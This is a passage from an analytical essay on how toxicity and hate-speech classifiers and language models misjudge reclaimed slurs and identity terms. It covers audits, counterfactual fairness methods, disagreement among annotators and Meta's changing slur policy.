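Dorn and colleagues tested how five language models judge reclaimed slurs. They made templates from 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another [slur] coworker", and filled them with eight different slurs. Trans and non-binary annotators judged whether each text would be harmful if written by a member of the group the slur targets, and if written by an outsider. The models judged the same texts and did worst when the text itself suggested that the writer belonged to the group, with F1 scores of 0.24 or less. Telling the models who the writer was and asking them to reason step by step helped only a little.

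Much the same behaviour could produce both these scores and Zhou and colleagues' 98.8%, even though they look like opposites. A classifier that flags every text has an F1 of 2*p* / (1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of texts that are toxic. That comes to 98.7% for the 553 tweets with slurs, but only 18% if one text in ten is toxic. So F1 can make indiscriminate flagging look excellent or terrible, depending on the share of toxic texts in the test. Dorn and colleagues' test was also hard by design, because they had chosen tweets that another classifier, Detoxify, already scored as highly toxic.

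*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collects more ordinary examples, with 3,405 harmless uses of more than 500 queer slang terms from Reddit, podcasts, and film and television subtitles. One small classifier, trained on comments released by Jigsaw, flagged 7.8% of these uses. Another, a version of BERT trained to detect implicit hate, flagged 31.2%. All of these flags are false positives if the annotators were right that the uses were harmless.

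The rates are lower than for reclaimed slurs in HateCheck, as expected, because the original glossaries describe only about 15% of the terms as slurs, derogatory or potentially offensive. Reclaimed slurs still got the highest scores, but the classifiers also gave high scores to drag slang such as "throw shade", which means to insult someone subtly and names no group. Much of this slang comes from Black and Latino communities, so the two kinds of bias overlap. Veloso and colleagues tested only small, older classifiers and say it is unclear whether larger models make the same mistakes.

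### Language models on 300 posts

The audit by Chance and Chang provides the most direct evidence on systems that might replace Perspective. It used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the N-word, the f-slur and "b\*tch". Members of the targeted communities had labelled the posts, and by majority vote they judged about 59% of the uses reclaimed and the rest derogatory.

Chance and Chang tested four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and AllenAI's WildGuard), with Perspective for comparison. They measured agreement with the community's labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. Answering "reclaimed" every time would have been right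 for 59% of the posts, and no system was more accurate than that without extra definitions in its prompt.

Agreement was highest for "b\*tch" and lowest for the N-word, where nearly every system scored below zero and the best, Llama 3, reached 0.04. Chance and Chang note that people well outside the targeted group use "b\*tch" in its reclaimed sense, which may have given the models more friendly examples to learn from, though the audit can't establish the cause. The models' explanations mentioned the LGBTQ community without prompting for the f-slur, but referred vaguely to "communities" and "empowerment" for the N-word.

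Systems built for moderation did not consistently do better than general models. ShieldGemma beat Gemma 2, the general model it is based on, but GPT-4o was slightly ahead of Omni-Moderation. Perspective was near the bottom, so some of the newer systems are a modest improvement.

The systems also failed in different ways. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and almost every derogatory one. LlamaGuard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the N-word and the f-slur at high rates and nearly always gave hate as the reason, although its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people. Omni-Moderation gave many reclaimed posts raised scores for hate and harassment, but scored many derogatory posts containing "b\*tch" close to zero.

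AllenAI built WildGuard to report whether a user's request to a chatbot is harmful, whether the chatbot's reply is harmful and whether the chatbot refused. Chance and Chang gave it social media posts that requested nothing, and counted "harmful request" as "derogatory". WildGuard's poor result is a good reason not to moderate a forum with it, but little evidence of how well it does the job it was built for. Chance and Chang also counted any "unsafe" verdict from LlamaGuard 3 as "derogatory", so if it had flagged a friendly but obscene post for its sexual content, that would have counted as misreading the slur.

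Another problem is that the annotators had to assume the writer belonged to the targeted group, but the basic prompt for the models left this assumption out. A model could therefore disagree with the annotators without misreading an ambiguous post, if it treated the writer as an outsider. A second prompt added the assumption and definitions of the two labels, which helped some models and hurt others.

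The audit used few posts, all in English and not very typical. Nearly half come from DynaHate, a collection that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. The annotators often disagreed, which limits how well any system could have done. The audit tested systems from 2024 or earlier, so it can't show how well the best current models would do. These limits are unlikely to fully explain the near-zero agreement on the N-word, but the exact scores deserve little weight.

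### When it makes sense to flag the word anyway

Besides flagging harmless posts, classifiers miss hateful ones, which can also do harm. Perspective missed 34% of the hateful slurs in HateCheck. Kurrek and colleagues cite research linking exposure to hate speech with depression, lower self-esteem and stress, and many people may read a hostile post before anyone removes it. Both mistakes often harm the same people. A gay man, for example, can have his own post removed by the filter and read somebody else's abuse on the same day.

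Whether a site should flag every use of a slur therefore depends on how common hostile uses are and how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the share of posts with the slur that are hostile, *M* the harm of missing a hostile post and *W* the harm of wrongly removing a harmless one. Per post, removing everything costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average, and removing nothing costs *p* × *M*. Removing everything is better when

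*W* / *M* < *p* / (1 − *p*)

The collections above give very different values for the right-hand side:

| Posts | Hostile share | Removing every use beats removing none if a wrongful removal is |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, slurs and similar words on Twitter | 97.5% | less than 39 times as bad as a missed attack |
| Kurrek and colleagues, f-slur or t-slur on Reddit | 59% | less than 1.4 times as bad |
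| Chance and Chang, three slurs | 41% | less than 0.7 times as bad |
| Kurrek and colleagues, N-word on Reddit | 38% | less than 0.6 times as bad |

A word-level default would be easy to defend on a real forum that matched the first row, because few people think losing a harmless post is 39 times as bad as being called a slur. On a forum that matched the last row, the same default would be right only for someone who thinks a wrongful removal is clearly the lesser harm. None of these shares reflects how often these uses occur naturally, so a site would have to estimate its own.

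Most sites have a third option, which is to let a classifier decide. Suppose it catches a share *h* of the hostile posts and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. Removing every use is then still the best choice only if *W* / *M* is also below

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *h*) / (1 − *f*)

If a classifier catches 90% of hostile uses of a slur and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, the second fraction is 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. When 59% of uses are hostile, removing every use of the slur is better than relying on this classifier only if a wrongful removal is less than about 0.18 times as bad as a missed attack. When 97.5% are hostile, the limit is about 5, down from 39 without the classifier. A classifier that uses context more accurately lowers the limit further, which makes removing every use harder to justify.

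The classifiers tested in HateCheck were far worse than that. Perspective caught 66% of the hateful uses and wrongly flagged 72% of the reclaimed ones. When a classifier flags a larger share of the harmless uses than of the hateful ones, either removing every slur or removing none always does at least as well as the classifier, whatever the harms are. A forum whose posts resembled the test sentences would have done better with one of those two rules.

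The harm of a false positive also depends on what happens after the flag. If a moderator reads the post within minutes and restores it, *W* is small, and flagging every slur for review can be sensible even where most uses are friendly. If the site automatically deletes the post and suspends the writer, *W* is much larger. A default that suits one forum can work badly on another. On Reddit's car forums, where people often use the t-slur as short for "transmission", automatic deletion would remove many posts about gearboxes.

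## Should the names of all groups get the same score?

Most identity terms have a counterpart that hardly anyone expects a classifier to penalise, such as "straight" for "gay" or "Christian" for "Muslim". Researchers can swap one for the other and see whether the score changes. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) tried this on a toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. The classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

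They propose a standard called counterfactual token fairness, under which such swaps should barely matter. Write f(x) for the score of a text x, and x′ for the same text with one identity term swapped for another. The two texts form a counterfactual pair, and a fair classifier satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text and every swap on a chosen list, where ε is the largest difference anyone is prepared to tolerate. To measure how far a classifier falls short, they average |f(x) − f(x′)| over all the swaps for a text, and then over all the texts. The same classifier gave "Some people are Muslim" 46%, "Jewish" 28% and "Christian" 4%. Compared with these three and "straight", the sentence about gay people has an average gap of (0.52 + 0.70 + 0.94 + 0.96) / 4, or 0.78. Across short non-toxic comments from another forum, the average gap was 0.14.

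Equal scores are easy to defend for sentences like these, since they count as similar cases under Kelly's norm of symmetry. Swapping the group names also avoids a problem with comparing error rates. People write different things about gay people and straight people, so if a classifier makes more mistakes on comments about one group, those comments may be harder to judge. The test also works on unlabelled comments because it only checks whether two scores match, although matching scores can both be wrong.

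### Pairs that should get different scores

Garg and colleagues make an exception for what they call asymmetric counterfactuals. "That's so gay" is a familiar insult on internet forums, while "That's so straight" is not, so the first arguably deserves a higher score. The same goes for stereotypes that people attach to one group but not another, and for attacks on an especially vulnerable group.

Requiring equal scores in these cases can hurt the people it is meant to help. Suppose the right scores are 0.9 for "That's so gay" and 0.1 for "That's so straight", but a classifier must give both the same score *s*, between those two. Its errors are 0.9 − *s* and *s* − 0.1, which add up to 0.8 whatever *s* is. A high *s* flags a harmless remark about straight people, while a low *s* lets through an insult that hurts gay readers. If developers have also trained the classifier not to raise the score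 for "gay" in harmless sentences, *s* will probably be low.

Praise may also deserve different scores depending on the group. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven moderation systems positive sentences about various groups, including members of the Ku Klux Klan. Mistral's moderation service gave the sentences about Klan members hate scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. OpenAI's service comes closer to treating all names equally, but a forum that wants to keep out praise for the Klan would prefer Mistral's. Somebody therefore has to decide which group names should be interchangeable in a test, and few people would include Klan members alongside Muslims and Christians.

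Garg and colleagues require equal scores only for comments that raters have labelled non-toxic, to avoid most asymmetric pairs. They reason that if a comment is toxic only because it attacks a vulnerable group, naming a different group will usually make it harmless, so the scores should differ. A comment that is already harmless will usually stay harmless, so the scores should match. They acknowledge that this doesn't exclude every asymmetric pair. A harmless comment about "black power", for example, can become toxic when "white" replaces "black", because "white power" is a white supremacist slogan.

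### Two ways to make the scores equal

The simplest method, blindness, replaces every identity term on the list with the same placeholder before the comment reaches the classifier. The placeholder shows that the comment names a group but not which one. Comments that differ only in a listed term therefore become identical and must get the same score.

The other method, counterfactual logit pairing, lets the classifier see the words but penalises it during training for treating them differently. Training normally minimises a loss *J*, which is large when the classifier's score disagrees with the raters' label. Logit pairing adds a second term:

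loss = *J* + λ × |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here g(x) is the logit of the score, the logarithm of the odds that the comment is toxic, and λ sets how much weight equality gets. The scores of 98% and 2% have logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, a difference of 7.8. With λ at 5, the penalty for that pair would be about 39, roughly ten times the ordinary loss for calling a harmless sentence 98% toxic. The classifier can reduce this penalty only by bringing the two scores closer together.

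Both methods worked on the example sentences, in the narrow sense that the scores became equal:

| Sentence | Original classifier | Blindness | Logit pairing (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 98% | 61% | 14% |
| Some people are Muslim | 46% | 61% | 14% |
| Some people are Jewish | 28% | 61% | 13% |
| Some people are straight | 2% | 61% | 14% |
| Some people are Christian | 4% | 16% | 14% |

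Garg and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if it scored above 50%, so the blind classifier wrongly flags the sentence about straight people, which the original classifier got right. It presumably learned to associate the placeholder with toxicity because the placeholder stands for "gay" as well as "straight". "Christian" was not affected because the researchers had left it off the list to see what would happen to a word the methods did not cover. Logit pairing is clearly better here because its scores are low as well as equal.

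On the short non-toxic comments, blindness reduced the average gap from 0.14 to zero and logit pairing reduced it to 0.002. Neither made the classifier noticeably worse at ranking toxic comments above non-toxic ones overall. But for words not on the list, blindness reduced the gap only from 0.091 to 0.090 and logit pairing reduced it to 0.076, so most of the benefit was limited to the listed words.

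The classifier with logit pairing also missed more of the toxic comments that contained identity terms. It missed 83 that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual, compared with none of the 20, so asymmetry explains about a third of the new misses. In some of the others, the identity term may have been useful but not decisive evidence.

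The workaround failed in practice. Applying logit pairing only to non-toxic comments still reduced the average gap on toxic comments from 0.241 to 0.029. Training on the non-toxic comments had given different identity terms very similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, so the model could no longer distinguish "gay" from "straight" in an insult either.

Later researchers looked for better ways to choose which pairs of sentences should get equal scores. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) estimates how likely each sentence is to occur and requires equal scores only if the swapped version is at least as likely as the original. Swapping the group in a sentence that expresses a stereotype tends to make it less likely, so the method exempts that pair. It needs no list of stereotypes, but what people usually say is a poor guide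 to which sentences are equally offensive. Straight men seldom announce that they are straight, so "I am a straight man" may be less likely than "I am a gay man". The method would then exempt this pair, even though it is one of the clearest cases for equal scores.

In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) asked human raters whether two versions of a comment should get the same label. A language model produced the second version by rewriting a real comment, following an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". It turned a comment about Muslim women and headscarves into one about Jewish men and yarmulkes, which swapping single words could not have done. Asking raters makes the prescriptive judgement explicit for each pair, but the method only looks for false positives, so it avoids hostile pairs, which are the hardest.

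### When the same insult names a different group

"That's so gay" and "That's so straight" mean different things to the people who use them, as do "black power" and "white power". Someone who believes that every group deserves the same protection can therefore accept different scores within each pair. The disagreement is over pairs such as "Women are disgusting" and "Men are disgusting", which make the same attack on different people. Different scores for these are justified only if one does more harm than the other.

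*Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, argues for equal treatment. In January 2023, Rozado tested the moderation system that OpenAI used with ChatGPT, combining 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 hostile sentences about each group. The average hate score was much higher for women than for men. Disabled, Black and gay people ranked at the top, and Republicans and wealthy people ranked at the bottom. Rozado concludes that the system often gave more protection to groups that left-leaning people see as disadvantaged, and argues that treating people differently by sex, ethnicity or sexual orientation is in most cases "deeply contrary to the values of liberal democracies".

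The usual definition of hate speech supports part of this argument, since sex is a protected characteristic for men as well as women. The definition doesn't usually cover wealth or political party, so we would expect low scores for insults to rich people and Republicans. Insults to Democrats should then score equally low, but they scored higher than insults to Republicans.

The ranking also doesn't fit a policy of protecting the vulnerable. Rozado notes that the system gave little protection to old people, poor people and people with little education. Insults to white people scored slightly higher than insults to Native Americans, which is not what we would expect from a policy based on historical disadvantage. The differences between groups were also modest compared with the effect of the rest of the sentence. Whether a sentence named women or men accounted for about 8% of the variation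 in scores, and which of four names for Democrats and Republicans it used accounted for about 2%.

People who favor different scores think an insult does more harm when its target group has a history of discrimination. *Lost in Moderation* defines hate speech as "a discursive act of discrimination", which helps to deny its targets equal rights and opportunities. By that definition, calling gay people disgusting is a stronger act of discrimination than calling straight people disgusting, even if both are equally rude, because it adds to a much longer record of lost jobs, broken families and violence. This argument suits a hate speech score better than a toxicity score, since rights are not part of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

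A group's vulnerability varies from place to place. Hindus are a majority in India and a small minority in the United States, and Christians are a minority in many countries, so a classifier used worldwide can't assign each name a single level of vulnerability. Vulnerability also varies between individuals. A teenage boy whose classmates send him "Men are disgusting" every day may suffer more than a woman who reads "Women are disgusting" once.

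Even if attacks on some groups do more harm, it doesn't follow that their names should raise the score. The earlier comparison of *M*, the harm of a missed attack, with *W*, the harm of a wrongful removal, also works for a single post. If the post's score is the true probability *p* that it is an attack, a site should remove it when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

When missing an attack and removing a harmless post do equal harm, the threshold for removal is 0.5. If a missed attack on a vulnerable group does twice as much harm, the threshold for that group falls to about 0.33. The site can therefore give the same insult the same score whichever group it targets, and still protect some groups more by removing posts about them at a lower score. But a lower threshold also removes more harmless posts that mention the group, many of them written by its own members. If losing such a post also does twice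 the usual harm, the threshold returns to 0.5. In that case, the group's vulnerability is a reason to work harder to reduce both kinds of mistake, but it doesn't justify scoring posts as more toxic just because they name the group.

### Later tests of moderation systems

Rozado tested only hostile sentences, which makes the results hard to interpret. A high score for insults to gay people could mean that OpenAI's system gave gay people special protection. It could also mean that the system had learned to penalise the word "gay" everywhere, in which case the apparent protection also penalised gay people whenever they mentioned themselves. Only tests on harmless sentences can distinguish the two explanations.

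*Lost in Moderation* provides such a test, though for 2024 and on different sentences. It audited services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Perspective. It used 34 pairs of neutral names, each matching a marginalised group with a dominant one, and swapped them in about 35,000 sentences. It then subtracted the score of the version naming the marginalised group from the score of the version naming the dominant group, so a negative result means that the marginalised group's name raised the score more.

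The result averaged −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. Names for women and for Black people had small negative effects, while names for Latino people often scored lower than names for white people. Most differences were larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, partly because a hateful sentence already scores high, so a name can add little. Amazon's service, for instance, penalised names for Muslims and Jews in harmless sentences but not in hateful ones.

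That pattern fits a learned penalty better than deliberate protection, which should appear mainly in hateful sentences. But it doesn't establish what OpenAI's system was doing in early 2023. By 2024, OpenAI's service was the least biased of the five.

A swap test can also miss a problem. Google's service wrongly flagged so many harmless texts about Muslims that the researchers expected the swaps to show a large penalty on Muslim names, but they showed none. The researchers suggest that related words outside their list, such as "Islam", may have caused the wrong flags. Google's service also flagged about 77% of the non-hateful posts in one collection, and when a classifier flags nearly everything, its flag rates can't differ much between groups.

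Hate speech detectors still wrongly flagged many texts about gay people in a test from September 2026. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) ran the detectors on texts that language models had written. Perspective correctly flagged 87 of the texts about gay people as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, so only about 15% of its flags on these texts were right. One text that detectors wrongly flagged began "Gay people are awesome".

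Fasching and Lelkes ran a larger version of Rozado's test on hostile sentences, with 7,668 sentences for each of 125 groups. Averaged over the seven systems, hate scores were 0.82 for sexual orientation, 0.79 for race and 0.77 for gender, but only 0.56 for political ideology and for education. Some of the difference arises because the group names included slurs, and slurs for racial and sexual minorities scored very high. Scores for individual groups don't fit a simple political pattern. OpenAI's newer service gave the same hostile sentences 0.81 when they were about Christians and 0.42 when they were about "woke people".

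Equal scores would not guarantee equal treatment by these systems either. Fasching and Lelkes asked the general-purpose language models to score each sentence and to say whether it was hate speech, and found that the score at which the answer changed to "yes" depended on the group. For Mistral Large, it was about 0.4 for Christians and about 0.5 for Asians, so a sentence scored at 0.45 would probably count as hate speech if it targeted Christians but not if it targeted Asians.

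Other 2026 results also show that models do not consistently favour minorities and neglect majorities. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimates how readily language models call a comment hateful, after accounting for its content. Most models did so more readily when the comment was about Jews. When it was about Black people, models that scored higher on a general index of ability mostly did so less readily, and weaker models more readily. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) measured how well eight models separated hateful texts from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They averaged 0.69 for texts about LGBTQ+ people, 0.67 for Christians, 0.59 for both Muslims and white people, and 0.57 for women. Differences in the texts about each group may explain part of this.

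Wang and Song removed that complication by putting the names of seven groups into the same 421 HateCheck sentences. They then compared each model's error rate for each group with its average for the other six. On harmless sentences, the gaps between groups mostly disappeared. On hateful ones, Hy4 Preview missed attacks on women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same attacks on other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. GLM-5.3-Flash treated a threat to murder "that woman" as exaggerated frustration with an individual, but called the same threat against "that trans person" hateful.

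Both sides of the dispute have reason to object to this. The sentences are identical, so equal protection requires equal scores, and women's history gives no reason to protect them less than the other groups. The study didn't test any dominant groups, so it can't show how the models treat them. Putting "men", "white people" and "straight people" into the same sentences would show whether the imbalance that Rozado found in 2023 still exists.

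## Who decides which words are offensive?

In January 2024, Meta added the word "tugeges" to its list of slurs for Swahili speakers. The word had spread during Kenya's 2022 election, and Meta considered it an insult to the intelligence of the Kikuyu, the country's largest ethnic group. Meta removed the word from the list eighteen months after adding it. According to the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, many Kenyans use it for anyone who follows a politician blindly. A classifier that learned Meta's rules would penalise "tugeges" only if it learned them while the word was listed.

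Meta had the power to make both decisions, but a decision by Meta may not be enough to make an association desirable. That authority might instead belong to the average rater or to the people the word targets. Or a word might be objectionable for moral reasons that hold regardless of what any of these people think.

### The average rater

Jigsaw and most academic researchers have in effect let raters decide, usually by asking a few people about each comment and keeping the average or majority view. Jigsaw defines toxicity partly by how readers react, so asking readers is the obvious method. It also stops a company from imposing its own taste on millions of people.

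The trouble is that the average depends on who is in the room. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five of the posts contained swearing, five were in African American English, and five expressed anti-Black views without any swearing, such as a complaint that there is no white history month. The participants then answered questions about their beliefs, including a standard set that psychologists use to measure racist beliefs. The table gives some of the correlations between beliefs and ratings:

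| Raters' beliefs | Anti-Black posts: rated offensive | Anti-Black posts: rated racist | Swearing: rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | no significant link |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | no significant link |
| People should be free to say offensive things | −0.39 | −0.47 | no significant link |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | −0.24 | 0.25 |

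Raters' racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in how racist they judged the anti-Black posts to be, a share found by squaring the correlation between the two. Raters' race mattered much less. Black raters gave these posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters 3.59.

People with traditional values were stricter than others about swearing and more lenient about prejudice. A company that happened to hire them to label its data would get a classifier with the same tendencies, and no one could tell why from the labels.

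The links were much weaker for African American English, where no correlation in this study exceeded 0.09, and Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found it. But in a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservative raters rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. They also gave significantly higher racism ratings to posts containing "n\*gga". Sap and colleagues suggest that some people treat any mention of race as racist.

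Fifteen hand-picked posts is a small sample, and the correlations don't prove that the beliefs cause the ratings. All the raters were American, whereas Ghosh and colleagues had people rate words country by country. Still, the results make it hard to believe that any pool of raters is neutral. Whoever chooses the raters partly determines which associations the classifier learns.

### Asking for opinions or giving raters a rule

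Developers can respond to this disagreement with either descriptive or prescriptive annotation, terms from *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021). In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions and the developers keep the differences, as a survey would. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply a rule that someone else wrote, even if they disagree with it, so the rule's writer decides what counts as offensive.

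The meaning of "correct association" depends on the approach. Suppose that adding a certain swear word to comments raises the share of a forum's members who find them toxic from 10% to 40%. Under the descriptive approach, adding the word should raise the score from that forum's classifier by about 30 percentage points. On a forum where people mind swearing less, the correct rise is smaller, regardless of whether either forum's members are being reasonable.

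Under the prescriptive approach, a word should raise the toxicity score by as much as the rule, properly applied, requires. If the rule is that the name of a religion never counts against a comment, "Muslim" should not raise the score at all, even if every rater dislikes Muslims. A rater who marks "I am a Muslim" as toxic has made an error under this approach, though the same label would be valid data under the descriptive approach.

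Röttger and colleagues tried both on 200 tweets, with 20 raters in each of three groups. One group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. Another got detailed guidelines, and the third got only a short definition of hate speech. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 again means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement:

| Instructions | Average agreement between raters | Kappa |
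|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement of 74% sounds respectable, but the two figures for that group imply that chance alone would have produced about 67%.

Giving raters the short definition worked no better than giving them none. Raters who got it seem to have fallen back on their own views. Many toxicity datasets were probably made in much the same way, with a sentence or two of instructions and a majority vote. Such labels don't follow a consistent rule or represent the opinions of any particular population, so a developer can't show that a classifier is right about either by showing that it matches the labels.

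Detailed guidelines produced far more agreement, which shows that the raters followed the rule but not that the rule was good. Guidelines that told raters to mark every tweet mentioning gay people as hateful might well produce an even higher kappa, since almost anyone could apply them.

A serious survey needs dozens or even hundreds of raters for each comment, and the developers have to choose in advance which population the raters come from. Nobody can easily tell an unusual opinion from a careless click, and if the developers then take a majority vote, they throw away the minority views they paid to collect. A company that has to remove or keep millions of posts will usually prefer a rule to a survey.

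### The operator's written policy

Users can dispute a written rule, and it gives them some protection against the moods of individual moderators. It also makes clear who is responsible. The company runs the site, and people who dislike its rules can go elsewhere, though that is harder when their friends and customers are all on Facebook.

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* defines slurs as "words that inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" because of a protected characteristic, often because they are connected with historical discrimination and violence. "Inherently" implies that the offence is in the word itself, which is also the view of most philosophers of slurs. But Meta allows people to use slurs about themselves in an empowering way, or to report or condemn someone else's speech, if the intention is clear. If it isn't, Meta may remove the post.

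Moderators can't tell which words are slurs from a definition this general, so Meta keeps a separate list for each "market", a combination of region and language. According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, regional staff study how people use a word and collect at least 50 posts containing it, then policy staff decide whether to add it to the list. Meta reviews the lists every year and asks civil society groups for suggestions.

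A sample of 50 posts can show that a word is often hostile, but it can easily miss rarer uses. If one use in fifty is friendly, a random sample of 50 posts has a 36% chance of containing no friendly uses. Moderators who later see a friendly use would then be working from a list that doesn't mention it. Meta's staff are also supposed to lean towards removing a post when it lacks context.

Meta's slur lists can be wrong even by Meta's own definition, as the case of "tugeges" shows. In early 2025, an automated system deleted a Facebook comment that used the word to mock a politician's supporters, and a moderator upheld the removal on appeal. A Kenyan government agency had called the word hurtful but had not treated it as hate speech. In December 2025, the Oversight Board found that "tugeges" did not meet Meta's definition of a slur when the comment appeared, and arguably had not met it when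 Meta listed the word.

The policy is harder to treat as an authority when Meta changes its definition of an attack. Meta rewrote its hate speech rules on 7 January 2025 (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). Slurs remained prohibited, but Fortune (2025) reported that users may now call gay people mentally ill. Meta also deleted a sentence saying that hate speech creates intimidation and may promote violence offline. The new rules no longer list calling transgender people "it" or declaring "I hate" a group as examples of prohibited attacks, as the old rules did.

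Meta's new rules still prohibit "Muslims are mentally ill" as an insult based on religion, but they allow "Gay people are mentally ill" because they make an exception for gender and sexual orientation. A classifier that followed the policy would have had to stop flagging the second sentence in January 2025, although its meaning had not changed since December and it presumably hurt the same people.

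Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) quotes two defences of the change. Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, pointed out that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. Zuckerberg's argument is about false positives, which a company could address by enforcing its existing rule more carefully. Only Kaplan's argument, which is about what should count as a false positive, gives a reason to permit the insult itself.

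Kaplan's argument has some force, because a private company that forbids a view held by many voters and legislators is taking a side in politics. But a company also takes a side by permitting that view, especially when the permission covers some groups and not others. Jenni Olson of GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, called the change "a complete break with best practices in content moderation". Olson and Kaplan disagreed about what Meta's policy ought to say, and reading the policy can't settle that.

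### The people the word is about

People who have had a slur shouted at them know things about it that others have to learn. They also suffer much of the harm when a classifier wrongly leaves an attack online or removes a friendly post. Both are strong reasons to ask them first which words are offensive.

Moderators who are fluent in a language can still misjudge reclaimed slurs. In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted ten pictures of Arabic words that people use to insult effeminate men. The caption said that the writer did not condone the insults and wanted to reclaim their power. Users reported the post several times, and five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed it. Three decided that it broke the rules, even though the rules allowed reclaimed uses. Meta eventually restored the post because an employee happened to notice its removal.

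The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) called the removal a clear error and told Meta to consult the minorities targeted by slurs in each country. Whether a word is offensive can depend on region, even within one language. After the Board took up the case, Meta took "z\*\*\*l" off its general Arabic slur list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa.

The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five more wrongly removed posts, from five countries. One was a video about a nineteenth-century Indian revolutionary whose surname is also a caste slur. Many Dalits, members of the communities the slur targets, now use the name with pride.

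Members of a group don't always agree about a word, so listening to the group is less simple than these Meta cases make it look. Chance and colleagues tested how far members agree on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs (the f-slur, the N-word and "b\*tch"). They drew the posts from about 12,000 on X and from existing datasets, choosing those a classifier had scored as either very toxic or not toxic. They recruited annotators from the targeted communities through organisations for Black people, queer people and women in AI, and 21 people completed the task.

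The annotators answered seven questions about each post, including whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and whether it was being reclaimed. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, once assuming that a member of the group had written it and once assuming that an outsider had. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, and negative when they disagree systematically.

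| | F-slur | N-word | "B\*tch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Overall agreement (alpha) | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Agreement on whether the use was derogatory | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on the kind of reclamation, if any | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Agreement on reporting, if a member wrote it | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Agreement on reporting, if an outsider wrote it | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |
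| Answers in favour of reporting, if a member wrote it | 29% | 24% | 41% |
| Answers in favour of reporting, if an outsider wrote it | 56% | 54% | 56% |

The overall figures appear to be averages over the seven questions. One optional question, about a secondary context for the slur, produced almost no agreement, but leaving it out would raise the averages only slightly. Agreement of 0.80 is usually considered high, and every question scored well below that.

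The last two rows, which come from the counts of answers, show that the annotators as a group were much more likely to report an outsider than a member, especially for using the N-word. But when outsiders' posts contained the N-word, the annotators agreed on which ones to report slightly less than chance would predict, so a group's clear overall tendency can still give a moderator almost no help with a particular post.

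Some disagreements came from missing context. One annotator thought that a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" referred to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. Others came from different views of the words themselves. Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of the annotators, and one, who is trans, did not reclaim the f-slur because it seemed to belong to gay men who are not trans. For this person, "the targeted group" was too broad a category for deciding who could reclaim the word. Two women said that "b\*tch" is more openly misogynist in some other countries than in the United States, where women and queer people also use it flippantly. Both people interviewed about the N-word thought that only Black people should use it.

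The study has limits, several of which the researchers point out. The few annotators had unusual expertise in AI and do not represent their communities. Some spoke English as a second language, and none received training. For "b\*tch", about 12% of the answers to the required questions were missing. No annotators came from outside the groups, so the study can't show whether members agree more or less than outsiders would.

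The low agreement is also less surprising given the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, where people giving their own opinions about ordinary tweets reached a kappa of only 0.20. The two studies used different statistics and posts, but the comparison suggests that much of the disagreement comes from asking for opinions. Members of a community might agree far more often if they first worked out a detailed rule together and then applied it. Nobody seems to have tried this with reclaimed slurs, and agreeing on the rule could be harder than applying it.

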